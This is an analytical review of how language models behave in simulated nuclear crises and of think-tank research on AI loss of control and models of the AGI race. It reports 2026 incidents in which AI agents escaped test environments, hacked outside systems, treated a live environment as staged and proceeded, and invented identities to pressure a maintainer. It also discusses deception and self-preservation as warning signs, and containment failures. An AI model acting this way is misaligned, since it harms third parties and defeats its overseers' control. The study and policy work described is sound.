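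Davis and colleagues were equally frank about the agents' limits. Nobody could validate the agents the way engineers validate a program for solving equations. The agents left out the personal and short-term political pressures on real leaders, and they depended on an "article of faith" that a reasonably stable and rational government behaves in consistent patterns. The builders expected people to overrule the agents and sometimes laugh at them, but thought the agents would be useful if they usually did as well as human control teams and helped analysts see exactly where they disagreed.

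### From imagined machines to language models

By 2020 RAND was also using war games to study the risks that machines themselves add to a conflict. Wong, Yurchak and colleagues (2020) reported in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in their game. They recommended evaluating new systems for their potential to escalate a conflict, and thought that past attacks by autonomous systems on friendly or civilian targets might help predict future failures. The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 are examples of such attacks.

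Deterrence theory had always assumed that the party being deterred was human. According to an article from Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation, governments would now have to consider people deterring machines, machines deterring people, and machines deterring each other. However, people decide how the imaginary machines in such a game behave, so the result supports a plausible worry about speed but cannot show how a particular AI system would respond to a threat.

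Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, let researchers study that question by testing the machine itself. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and co-authors had several models play invented nations. Most models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The same year, Max Lamparth and co-authors gave models and human national security experts the same crisis between the United States and China, without nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their answers changed with the details of the scenario.

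### Twenty-one nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, February 2026) reports the most detailed test of this kind. Kenneth Payne, of King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

The two countries resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. State Alpha had 1,944 nuclear warheads to State Beta's 347, but Beta had far more troops. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, and then chose a signal (a public statement of what it intended to do) and an action, which could differ from the signal. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to nuclear attacks on cities and were adapted from a ladder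 of escalation that Herman Kahn published in 1965.

Payne also built accidents into the games. Whenever a model took an action at the level of nuclear signaling or above, the program had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with one up to three steps higher. Only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended. Accidents happened in 86% of the games, close to the 88% expected if each side takes ten such actions with a 10% risk each time.

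Nine games had no deadline apart from a general limit of 40 turns, and the other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. In the table, the wins exclude games a model played against itself, but the nuclear columns include them.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games in which it reached a limited nuclear strike or higher | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
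| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 12 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 11 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 9 of 14 | 2 of 14 |

GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most when a game had a deadline. Without one, it was usually restrained, and its opponents exploited this. With one, it reached the level of a nuclear strike in every game. In a contest over mineral deposits, it was behind on the fifteenth and last turn, reasoned that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat," and won with a limited nuclear strike. In another game, Claude was close to victory one turn before the deadline and mistook GPT-5.2's restraint for weakness. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won.

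A known last turn removes the threat of punishment, as it did in round 100 of Flood and Dresher's experiment, but that cannot be the whole explanation. GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns, the stated limit, in a scenario about alliances, and neither side went beyond nuclear signaling. The scenarios with deadlines differed in other ways too. In one, the enemy was about to launch, and in another, defeat would destroy the model's government. Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the effect of a deadline from that of the story around it.

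Payne reports that 95% of the games involved the use of tactical nuclear weapons. This figure is slightly too high if it counts every action at or above that level on the ladder, because two of the higher steps are threats to attack cities, not attacks. All-out war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, on the fourth turn of the scenario about an imminent enemy launch. GPT-5.2 reached it twice. According to the main text, it chose a lower step each time and an accident escalated that to all-out war, but some of the paper's footnotes contradict this and describe all-out war as GPT-5.2's own choice.

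When a model took an action at the level of nuclear signaling or above, its opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. No model chose any of the ladder's eight concessions, which began with a symbolic gesture of restraint. The mildest action any model took was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which made up about 7% of choices.

The gap between signals and actions is harder to interpret. Claude and GPT-5.2 did roughly what they had announced about three quarters of the time, and Gemini half the time. Claude was reliable in minor confrontations, but more than half of its nuclear-level actions went further than it had signaled. Payne calls this deception and connects it to Schelling's work on credibility. But according to one appendix, an opponent saw each signal only on the following turn, when it could also see the action. A false signal therefore could not mislead the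 opponent about the move in progress, though it could affect the model's reputation.

Some of the models' apparent character also came from their instructions. Gemini often described unpredictability as a useful tool, which recalls Schelling's threats that leave something to chance. But the briefing for Beta's leader used the words "unpredictable", "cunning" and "dramatic". Payne replies that each model kept its own style whichever country it played. The contrast between models is good evidence for this, since two copies of Claude playing each other reached nuclear use on the fourth turn, while two copies of GPT-5.2 never did.

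### The same question five times

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), an August 2026 study by CSIS and the AI company Scale AI, asked models to recommend one option in each of 151 short scenarios. Seventy-six concerned escalation in a crisis. The rest dealt with arms control, whether to acquire nuclear weapons, and how strongly to oppose another country's nuclear program. The researchers produced 9,514 prompts by changing the country the model was advising and adding sentences to some scenarios. They gave each prompt five times to each of eight American and Chinese models, shuffling the options each time, and collected about 380,000 responses.

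The escalation scenarios had five options: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, and using nuclear force. The table shows how the choice of a nuclear option varied.

| What the researchers varied | Result in the escalation scenarios |
|---|---|
| The model | Nuclear options made up 8% of answers from ERNIE and 23% from GLM, both Chinese models |
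| The country receiving advice | The average was 10% for the United States, 20% for Pakistan and 31% for North Korea |
| Added sentences about a threat to national survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike | The share rose by 8.3 points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM, with no significant change for the other five |
| Nothing except the order of the options | For 24% of prompts, a model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers |

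Nearly all the answers involving nuclear weapons were threats. Every model recommended using the weapons in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts. DeepSeek was the least consistent, at 25%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro the most, at 72%. A more consistent model was not necessarily more restrained, since Gemini recommended nuclear use more often than any other model, even though it also chose no escalation most often. Part of the inconsistency arose because the researchers used a setting that makes a model's output partly random. A different setting might make the answers more consistent without improving them.

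The differences between countries may reflect their nuclear policies rather than bias. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, so a model might reasonably advise it differently than it would advise the United States. In a smaller follow-up test, a quarter of the responses about China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. North Korea's high figure could reflect the country's strategy, its reputation in the text used to train the models, or both, and researchers cannot tell which from the benchmark.

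A model's behavior in a crisis was also a poor predictor of its answers to other nuclear questions. Claude was among the least forceful models on escalation, yet it rejected arms control agreements more often than five of the other seven. All the models opposed acquiring nuclear weapons in almost all of their answers.

### From game moves to advice

Nuclear use appeared in 95% of Payne's games but in fewer than 2% of any model's answers on the benchmark. Part of the difference arises because each game gave the models many chances to strike. The games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two sides made about 31 moves in each. If each move had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, 47% of the games would still include one. A 9% chance per move would be enough to produce 95%. The models in the games were therefore more willing to use nuclear weapons than those on the benchmark,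 but the difference per move was much smaller than the gap between 95% and 2%.

Payne's rules explain some of the rest. On each turn, the side that took the more escalatory action usually gained territory, in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a side that gained enough won the game. The game ended in mutual destruction only if both sides chose all-out war on the same turn, so a model that alone chose it could destroy its opponent's cities and win. Concessions cost territory, and several of the scenarios warned that backing down would bring disaster. A player trying to win had little reason to concede, so the absence of accommodation is weaker evidence about the models than it first appears.

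The rules do not explain why the models behaved so differently. Payne suspects that training on human ratings, which developers use to make models helpful and harmless, made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate until defeat looked certain. He cannot prove this without access to the training data. Still, GPT-5.2's change in behavior under a deadline is a good reason not to judge a model safe based only on how it acts in calm conditions.

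The benchmark had no winner, but it required models to choose among fixed options. Real advisers can propose a private message, a conditional offer or a delay to gather information. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of prompts, the models chose it in 19% of the escalation responses and 14 of the 24 arms control responses. On arms control, they proposed cooperation with conditions instead, so the forced choice probably made them look less cooperative than they would be in conversation. In most of the other "None of the above" responses, their alternatives combined or qualified the listed options.

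Neither study tested people. Payne argues that the models lacked the taboo against nuclear weapons, but human players under the same rules might also have used them, since they would know the cities were imaginary. Slovic and Lin's survey had already found considerable public support for an imagined nuclear strike. Lamparth's study compared models with experts, but it used older models and had no nuclear options. Jensen and colleagues recommend putting their scenarios to experts, but warn that experts may disagree sharply with each other.

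The numbers also date quickly. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models since Payne's games, and these may not behave the same way. Another 2026 study, by R. Touchent, found that language can also affect the results, with some models recommending a nuclear strike far less often when told to reason in Japanese instead of English.

The inconsistency is the result most likely to matter for real advice, because it does not depend on knowing the right answer. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five, an official who tests it once has an 80% chance of missing this. If ten analysts then ask it the same question independently, there is an 89% chance that at least one will get that recommendation. The chatbot's single wrong answer to an analyst about the Chinese ship's cargo was enough to start preparations for a boarding. Jensen and colleagues say seven of the nine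 nuclear-armed states have now pledged human control in some form, but these pledges do not prevent such an answer from reaching the people in control.

When the Red Agent made a strange decision, RAND's programmers could find and rewrite the rule behind it. A language model gives reasons for its choices, but Payne notes that these may be rationalizations rather than the actual cause. A ministry that dislikes a model's advice can change the model's instructions, documents or tools, but it must then test the result as a different system. Jensen and colleagues therefore want the military to evaluate each complete system before using it, and to ask the system every question more than once.

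## Advanced AI as a national security risk, 2021 to 2026

Testing a complete system before the military uses it can protect a government from bad advice, but it does not prevent harm that a model causes while its developer is still testing it, as happened in 2026. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that people might be unable to stop a machine pursuing the wrong purpose, but for decades defense think tanks mostly studied machines as parts of weapons and warning systems. As late as 2018, Geist and Lohn set superintelligence aside in their study of nuclear risk.

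*Technology Roulette*, a paper that former Navy Secretary Richard Danzig wrote for CNAS, was an early exception. It was about the risk of losing control of advanced technology. Open Philanthropy supported the work with a 2017 grant, then recommended another $400,352 so that Danzig could take the paper's ideas to officials in the United States and abroad.

### From accidents to catastrophes

In a CSET brief, Arnold and Toner (2021), in *AI Accidents*, argued that AI could cause disasters without anyone misusing it. They described three kinds of failure and invented cases to illustrate them:

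- A robustness failure happens when unfamiliar input makes a system malfunction. In one case, glare over the Bering Strait looks like missile launches to an American defense system, which automatically fires interceptors. Chinese radar detects them, and Chinese commanders order a retaliatory strike.
- A specification failure happens when a system pursues something subtly different from what its designers wanted. A chip manufacturer tells its software to minimize unplanned stoppages on the packaging line. The software wrecks the machines that make the chips, so the packaging line never has to start.
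- An assurance failure happens when people cannot adequately monitor or control a system. Dispatchers watch software send ambulances from all over New York to a few hospitals in Queens, and do nothing because its strange decisions have always worked out before.

The missile case drew on the Soviet false alarm of 1983 and the Vincennes, but the three categories came from DeepMind's safety team. CSET was introducing policymakers to ideas AI researchers already used, including misalignment, which covers most specification failures. The brief mentioned only in passing that a system might learn to resist control during training.

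Arnold and Toner expected more accidents when competitors rushed, systems ran too fast for people to intervene, or many users relied on copies of one model. They wanted the government to collect reports of accidents and near misses, as it does for aviation, and thought it might even cooperate with China on preventing accidents.

In *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), CNAS tried to distinguish catastrophic risks from existential ones. It classified crises by how well governments could cope with them. An emergency calls for a local response, and a disaster calls for a regional one. A catastrophe requires the highest level of state response and is at first unmanageable or mismanaged. An existential event would overwhelm every state and end civilization or the human species.

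These definitions allowed officials to plan for AI catastrophes without first agreeing on whether AI might kill everyone. They also made the classification of a crisis depend as much on the government's preparation as on the machine, so the same failure might be a disaster in a well-prepared country and a catastrophe in another. Loss of control was one of more than 20 issues CNAS listed, along with older concerns such as automation bias and tight coupling.

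CNAS thought AI catastrophes were especially likely to start in China, because of its rapid development of AI, its record of mismanaging crises and its censorship of news about accidents. The best-known incidents of 2026 involved American models, which is a reason for caution about the prediction but doesn't refute it, because censorship would also hide Chinese incidents. The Chinese government had at least begun to plan. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), China's national emergency plan of February 2025 listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics.

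### RAND's five problems

RAND presented its own list to a Senate subcommittee in March 2025. The witness was Jim Mitre, a RAND vice president whose name has nothing to do with the MITRE organization. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, summarized a paper he had written with his colleague Joel Predd. The five problems are:

1. Wonder weapons. AGI might suddenly give one country a decisive weapon, such as a cyberattack so thorough that the victim could not retaliate in kind.
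2. Systemic shifts. AGI might change the balance of power more broadly, for example by favoring forces that hide over forces that search. The country that adopts AGI most effectively might gain more than the one that invents it.
3. Empowered nonexperts. AGI might coach untrained people through the steps of making dangerous weapons. Mitre noted that knowing how to build a weapon of mass destruction is not the same as building one, but AI agents might also do some of the work.
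4. Artificial entities. AGI might act on its own in ways its makers did not intend. In an extreme case it would resist being turned off, because it could not achieve its goal if it were off.
5. Instability. The race to build AGI might lead to war. Governments would act on what they believed their rivals were about to achieve, whether or not they were right.

The AI system itself is the source of danger only in the fourth problem. In the others, the danger comes from what people do with AI or fear that others will do with it. The fifth extends Geist and Lohn's argument about mobile missiles, that a capability can destabilize if rivals merely believe it exists.

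Mitre also warned that progress on one problem could make another worse, according to NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), a summary of a talk he gave that June. For example, a government might slow development to reduce the risk of losing control, then worry that a rival would get a wonder weapon first. The testimony included no probabilities, so senators could not use it to judge which problem deserved the most money. In his spoken remarks, Mitre asked the government to plan for contingencies, including a loss of control.

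### Could AI kill everyone?

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), RAND's Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon tested the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They looked for such a scenario by considering how a hostile AI might use nuclear war, engineered pathogens or deliberate damage to the climate.

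Even a disease that killed 99.99% of eight billion people would fall short of extinction, leaving 800,000 alive. The researchers thought that a war using every nuclear weapon in the world would probably leave survivors too. Pathogens were a greater threat than nuclear war or climate change, according to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*. Ordinary climate change was unlikely to cause extinction, though an AI might do much more damage by having powerful greenhouse gases manufactured on an industrial scale.

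In every scenario, the AI would have to adopt extinction as a goal and gain control of the physical systems that could cause it. It would also have to persuade people to help, or deceive them, for long enough to avoid being stopped, and keep running after the people who maintained it were dead.

The four requirements are probably not independent, just as errors in radars that share a fault are not. A system able to run power stations and factories without people would probably also be good at deceiving them. If each requirement had a 10% chance, multiplying the probabilities would give a 1 in 10,000 chance of all four together, which is probably too low.

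The researchers could not describe a scenario that was certain to end in human extinction, but they could not rule it out. Vermeer, who explained the study in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, favored stronger safety measures rather than a halt to AI research. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reported that, according to the study, AI could still cause great devastation short of extinction if it had that aim, access to critical systems and the authority to make decisions.

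The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on these dangers, objected that RAND had concentrated on the wrong obstacle. It argued that an AI that had already taken control of human society would not need an exotic weapon. The AI could order some people to kill others, as governments have done in past genocides, and take as long as it liked. The objection is sound if the AI has already taken control, but RAND's scenarios are more informative about the period before that, when people could still notice and resist. The two sides disagree mainly about whether AI could take control, and neither the difficulty of killing everyone nor the history of genocide can settle that question.

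### Planning for a loss of control

Two months later, RAND published *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study of how governments should prepare for a less extreme event. It defined loss of control as a situation in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. The definition is broad enough to include incidents that people later bring under control.

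The warning signs were abilities that could help a model escape supervision, including deception, self-preservation and copying itself without permission. Researchers had already seen early versions of these in advanced models. But developers did most of the testing themselves, with little outside checking, and a model may behave differently in a test than in ordinary use. Companies also had no agreed threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response.

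Somani and colleagues recommended that developers write and practice escalation procedures and prepare ways to contain a model quickly. They wanted governments to agree on a definition and detection criteria, consider mandatory reporting, and protect employees who report problems. They warned that containment might fail if an AI had gained control of significant resources before anyone noticed.

Any threshold again requires a choice between false alarms and missed attacks. If hospitals and banks depend on a model, shutting it down by mistake could do serious harm. One possible solution is to respond in stages, as RAND proposed for bombers in 1956. An operator might cut one suspicious program's internet access immediately, but wait for confirmation before closing a data center.

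In February 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) proposed a scale for such decisions in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, which adapts a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. Analysts list worrying behaviors in advance, watch for evidence of them and assign a level from 0 to 5. Level 0 is normal operation, and at level 5 corrective measures no longer work and the harm is widespread.

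RAND has also run "Day After AGI" exercises, in which officials act as senior members of the National Security Council and recommend a response to an AI crisis (Predd, Chessen and Smith, *Infinite Potential*, 2025). RAND first used the "Day After" format for nuclear crises in the 1990s. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on similar sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, in which 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, helped develop these sessions.

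Another RAND team returned to the Delphi method, which RAND invented in the 1950s to collect expert opinion through repeated questionnaires. In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) asked 24 American experts which laws and policies would best reduce the risk of AI catastrophes, because nobody knew how well the existing safeguards worked.

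### Donors and influence

RAND reorganized as this work grew. Mitre was the first director of its Global and Emerging Risks division, which studies threats to civilization and global security and includes a Center for the Geopolitics of Artificial General Intelligence.

The center can study subjects that no government agency has commissioned. It initiated Abraham, Kavner and Moon's *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) and paid for it with RAND's operating income and gifts. The donors it names include Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures, Longview and Founders Pledge. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna are Open Philanthropy's main funders, and Good Ventures is their foundation.

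This money was already controversial in 2023. That October, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding AI fellows who worked in congressional offices and federal agencies. In December, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy had given RAND more than $15 million that year, and that RAND staff had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, had been the founding director of CSET, which Open Philanthropy had launched. Critics said the donors were drawing attention to speculative disasters and away from present harms such as biased software. They also feared that the resulting rules would protect the largest AI companies from competition.

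RAND defended the work as the kind of advice it exists to give policymakers. It now states in its reports that donors have "no influence over research findings or recommendations", but that statement does not cover the choice of research questions, which drew much of the criticism. The extinction study is mild evidence that donors did not influence findings, since donors who feared extinction would hardly have asked for its conclusion. The critics have the better argument about the choice of questions, because RAND sought philanthropic money partly to study questions its government clients were not asking. Donor influence on the agenda does not make the questions bad. The Air Force had shaped RAND's early agenda in much the same way, and the work on vulnerable bombers was still valuable.

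Founders Pledge has also recommended funding CNAS to help governments and companies respond to early "AI warning shots", and CNAS soon had a real case it could describe that way.

### The escapes of 2026

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, one of them unreleased, had broken out of a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models were taking a cybersecurity test and went looking for the answers. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) describes about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. According to CNAS's *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026), OpenAI apparently did not know what its models had done until Hugging Face publicly described the attack, about a week after the escape.

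Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found six, about 1 in 23,500, in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to systems, which belonged to three organizations in all. That rate probably understates the danger in runs with a live internet connection, which most of the tests were not supposed to have. Claude's instructions said the environment was simulated and offline, but a configuration error had left it connected. In one run, Claude recognized that its plan would be a real attack if the internet were real, decided the environment was staged and went ahead. Software it published ran on 15 outsiders' computers. In 1979, NORAD's staff briefly faced the opposite problem when a simulated attack appeared on a live display.

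IST considered a third case the most worrying. During a test by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure its maintainer, who rejected the code. The agents in these tests were allowed to use the internet, but not to do this.

IST rated the incidents Level 2 because the behavior had spread from test environments to real systems and several signs pointed to the same problem. The agents' actions seemed aimed at finishing their tasks, with no sign of a larger goal. In every case, some safety filters were off, nobody was monitoring the agents in real time, and the agents could reach the internet in some way.

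CNAS treated the OpenAI incident as a failure of alignment, which it called an unsolved scientific problem. In *Out of Bounds* (CSIS, 2026), Mehta emphasized flaws in the AI companies' cybersecurity and in AI regulation. The Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, used Perrow's term in *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026).

The security explanation accounts for much of what happened, since better monitoring might have stopped the agents early. But IST reports that earlier OpenAI models had met the same obstacle in the test environment and stopped trying. The weakness already existed, and a more capable model got past a barrier that had held against earlier ones. This supports CNAS's view that companies cannot rely on containment alone.

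These explanations led to different remedies. CNAS asked for more alignment research, mandatory incident reporting and more money for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, which had about $10 million a year, compared with about $88 million for its British counterpart. Helen Toner, by then CSET's executive director and a former member of OpenAI's board, focused on what companies do before they release a model. In *Helen Toner* (2026), a commentary in *Fortune*, she pointed out that no existing policy would have required OpenAI to tell even the government. She proposed testing each company's best internal models regularly, perhaps every quarter, and eventually placing government examiners inside AI companies, as bank regulators do. *When It Comes to AI, Why Is ‘Out of Control’ the Goal?* (2026), a Foundation for Defense of Democracies article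 in *The National Interest*, also called for stronger federal oversight.

In RAND's *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) expected "normal AI accidents" to become a lasting condition and argued that countries able to withstand them would have an advantage. Suppose, with invented figures, that one country gains 100 a year from advanced AI but loses 40 to accidents, while another starts three years later, gains the same amount and loses only 15. The second country's total net gain is larger by the eleventh year. The argument is a persuasive case for safety to officials who care most about competition. It works less well for a catastrophe that would stop the race altogether, and Jackson deliberately concentrated on smaller accidents.

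### The White House accord

At first, the government dealt with the companies privately. In August, Tucker's *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (2026) reported that officials and companies were discussing secret safety measures and that lawmakers had criticized the administration's approach as ad hoc. In early September, a majority of the national security professionals in a survey judged the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe to be at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI. IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) notes that the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against dangerous AI, supported the survey.

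On September 29, the White House announced an accord with AI companies and an executive order on what it calls "super intelligence". *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with companies instead of regulating them. The accord's commitments are voluntary, so a company can withdraw when it has something to hide. This makes them weaker than the mandatory reporting that CNAS proposed in July.

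The testing center that CNAS wanted to strengthen, since renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, now faces questions about its independence. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had recently asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office. A larger budget would help the center find dangerous behavior, but the public also needs to know that it can publish findings the White House dislikes.

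Chatham House (2026) had suggested in March that only a crisis, such as a loss of control, might persuade governments to accept international rules on AI, as Chernobyl had persuaded them to accept rules on nuclear safety. The summer's incidents did far less damage than Chernobyl, and the accord that followed was domestic.

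## Models of the race to artificial general intelligence, 2025 and 2026

The White House accord does not bind Chinese developers, and a government that fears losing to a rival has a reason to avoid stricter rules at home. In 2025, Abraham and colleagues at RAND returned to the prisoner's dilemma, which Flood and Dresher had tested there in 1950, to work out when that fear makes a race unavoidable. They wanted a model simple enough for officials to see which risks come from the technology and which from a failure to cooperate.

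### The 2025 model

Two countries each choose between a cautious strategy and an accelerated one, which shifts resources away from reducing risk. Each chooses once, without knowing the other's choice. Exactly one of them will develop AGI, and that country gets A. The other gets a smaller amount, B, because it can still adopt the technology later. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of developing AGI. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance is x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose an amount, c, which represents the added risk of misuse, war or a loss of control.

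One country's expected payoffs are:

| | Other country is cautious | Other country accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| This country is cautious | 0.5A + 0.5B | xA + (1 − x)B − c |
| This country accelerates | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 0.5A + 0.5B − c |

If the other country is cautious, accelerating changes this country's payoff by (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c, where the first term is the extra chance of winning multiplied by the difference in payoff between winning and losing. If the other country is accelerating, c is subtracted from this country's payoff whatever it does, so accelerating raises its payoff by (0.5 − x)(A − B). In this model, it is therefore always best to accelerate against a country that accelerates.

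If (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, a country gains by accelerating when the other is cautious, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Both countries accelerate, though both would be better off if neither did. If c is greater, the game is a coordination game with two equilibria, one in which both are cautious and a worse one in which both accelerate.

Suppose, using invented figures, that A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3. Accelerating against a cautious rival then gains 0.2 × 80 = 16, before subtracting the cost.

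| | c = 10 | c = 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Both cautious | 60 each | 60 each |
| One accelerates alone | 66, and 34 for its rival | 51, and 19 for its rival |
| Both accelerate | 50 each | 35 each |

When c is 10, a country can raise its payoff from 60 to 66 by accelerating alone, so an agreement to be cautious would not last. When c is 25, accelerating alone lowers its payoff to 51, so neither country wants to break the agreement first.

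Trust still matters when c is 25. If q is the probability that the rival is accelerating, caution is worth 60 − 41q and acceleration is worth 51 − 16q. A government does better by accelerating if it thinks q is above 36%. Schelling's surprise-attack game has the same structure, since each side's only reason to strike is fear of the other.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argued that the race is a trust dilemma of this kind. People who want the United States to race usually assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments care most about survival. Katzke and Futerman replied that the same assumptions make a race extremely dangerous, because it would raise the risks of a great-power war, of losing control of the AI and of undermining liberal democracy. In the RAND model's terms, their argument is that a very large A would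 come with a very large c. The LessWrong post *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* points out that the popular argument "if we don't build it, they will" assumes a prisoner's dilemma.

The RAND model cannot settle this disagreement because nobody has measured A, B, x or c. It also assumes that both governments see the same figures. If they don't, one optimistic government is enough to start the race. For example, if one believes that c is 25 and the other believes it is 10, the second will accelerate whatever the first does, and the first, knowing this, will do the same.

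### The cost of a second accelerator

Abraham and colleagues describe their model as "mathematically neutral", but its results depend heavily on the assumption that one accelerating country creates the full risk. They acknowledge that the game would change if a second accelerator added more risk, but they do not work through an example, so the following calculation is not theirs.

If the other figures stay the same but one accelerating country lowers each side's payoff by 10 and two lower it by 30, a country facing a cautious rival still gets 66 by accelerating and 60 by holding back. Facing an accelerating rival, it now gets 30 by accelerating and 34 by holding back. Racing is no longer always best, and each country does better by doing the opposite of what the other does.

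Game theorists call this chicken, after the contest in which two drivers head toward each other and the one who swerves loses. RAND's appendix describes the conditions for chicken as generally unrealistic for AGI, but that judgment depends on the assumption about a single accelerator. Chicken is also risky, because a government could gain by publicly committing to race in the hope that its rival would settle for 34. If both governments did this before learning of the other's commitment, each would get 30.

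For this to happen, the second accelerator has to add more than 16 to the loss. If each country's project had an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would rise from 10% to 19%. With a loss of 10 for one accelerator and 19 for two, the second adds only 9, and the game would still be a prisoner's dilemma. The second accelerator is more likely to add a large loss if the danger comes from the rivalry itself, for example because each side skips safety tests when it sees the other catching up.

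### Repetition and verification

Governments can change course as AI develops, so Abraham and colleagues also modeled a game with many rounds. In each round, AGI fails to arrive with probability p. If so, both countries collect an interim return from ordinary progress in AI and choose again. When AGI arrives, they receive the payoffs from the original game and play stops.

If neither country reacts to the other's past choices, mutual caution is stable only when

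((1 − p) ÷ p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F,

where C is the interim return to each country when both are cautious and F is the return to a country that accelerates alone. With c at 10 and p at 0.9, C must be at least 0.67 higher than F. That would be hard to achieve if faster developers also earn more in the meantime.

Countries can do better by punishing a rival that accelerates. Under the strategy known as a grim trigger, both are cautious until one accelerates, after which both accelerate for good. Suppose that the interim return is 5 each when both are cautious, 3 each when both accelerate, and 8 for a country that accelerates alone. With c still at 10, RAND's formulas give these results:

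| Chance that AGI does not arrive in a round | Average number of rounds until AGI | Value of staying cautious | Value of accelerating and being punished from the next round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 105 | 83 |
| 50% | 2 | 65 | 63.5 |
| 20% | 1.25 | 61 | 65 |

The threat of punishment stops working when AGI seems close. Flood and Dresher's players had the same problem in the last rounds of their game. So an agreement that has held for years could collapse when both governments start to believe that AGI is near, even if neither has a new reason to distrust the other.

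Punishment also requires a country to notice that its rival has accelerated. In the table, this takes one round. With p at 90%, a country that accelerates in secret for five rounds can expect about 102, slightly less than the 105 it would get from caution. If the secret lasts six rounds, it can expect about 106, which is more than caution would bring. At that value of p, inspectors could take up to five rounds to detect a violation and still deter it.

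Verification helps in a different way when c is 25 and the countries play only once. Each government then wants to be cautious if it is confident that the other will be too, and inspections could lower its estimate of q below 36%. Inspections would not help in a single game with c at 10, because a government would accelerate even if it were certain that its rival would be cautious.

### Sabotage, preemption and human players

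In the RAND paper *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) modeled the United States and China as choosing between cooperation and sabotage. In the basic game, their economies grow fastest if they cooperate, but each country does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does, so both choose sabotage. Root then added repeated play, the option of striking first, and wonder weapons that might come from an AGI breakthrough. Each addition made the rivalry worse. Cooperation became possible only when Root included risks that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of dangerous systems.

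The two RAND papers differ on repeated play, which could sustain cooperation in the 2025 model but increased instability in Root's. Both results can be correct, because repeated play helps if a cheated country can still punish the cheater later, but helps much less if each round of sabotage weakens the victim. More importantly, cooperation becomes easier in both models when the two governments see a large shared danger.

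Games with human players give some idea of how officials might react. Predd and colleagues reported that players in RAND's Two Moonshots exercises who believed in a first-mover advantage favored more aggressive responses, as the 2025 model predicts for people who think A is much larger than B. But the belief may not have caused the aggression, because players who were already hawkish may also have been more inclined to expect a decisive advantage.

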